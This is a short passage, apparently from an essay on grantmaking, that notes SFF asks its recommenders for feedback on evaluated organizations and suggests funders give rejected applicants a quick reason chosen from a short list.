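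SFF does a little more by asking its recommenders for some positive or negative feedback on the organizations they evaluate, according to a comment on Habryka's announcement. A funder with less time could have staff choose one reason from a short list. At 30 seconds each, 500 applications would take just over four hours. A newcomer could then at least learn whether to improve the plan, find a partner with more experience or try another funder.
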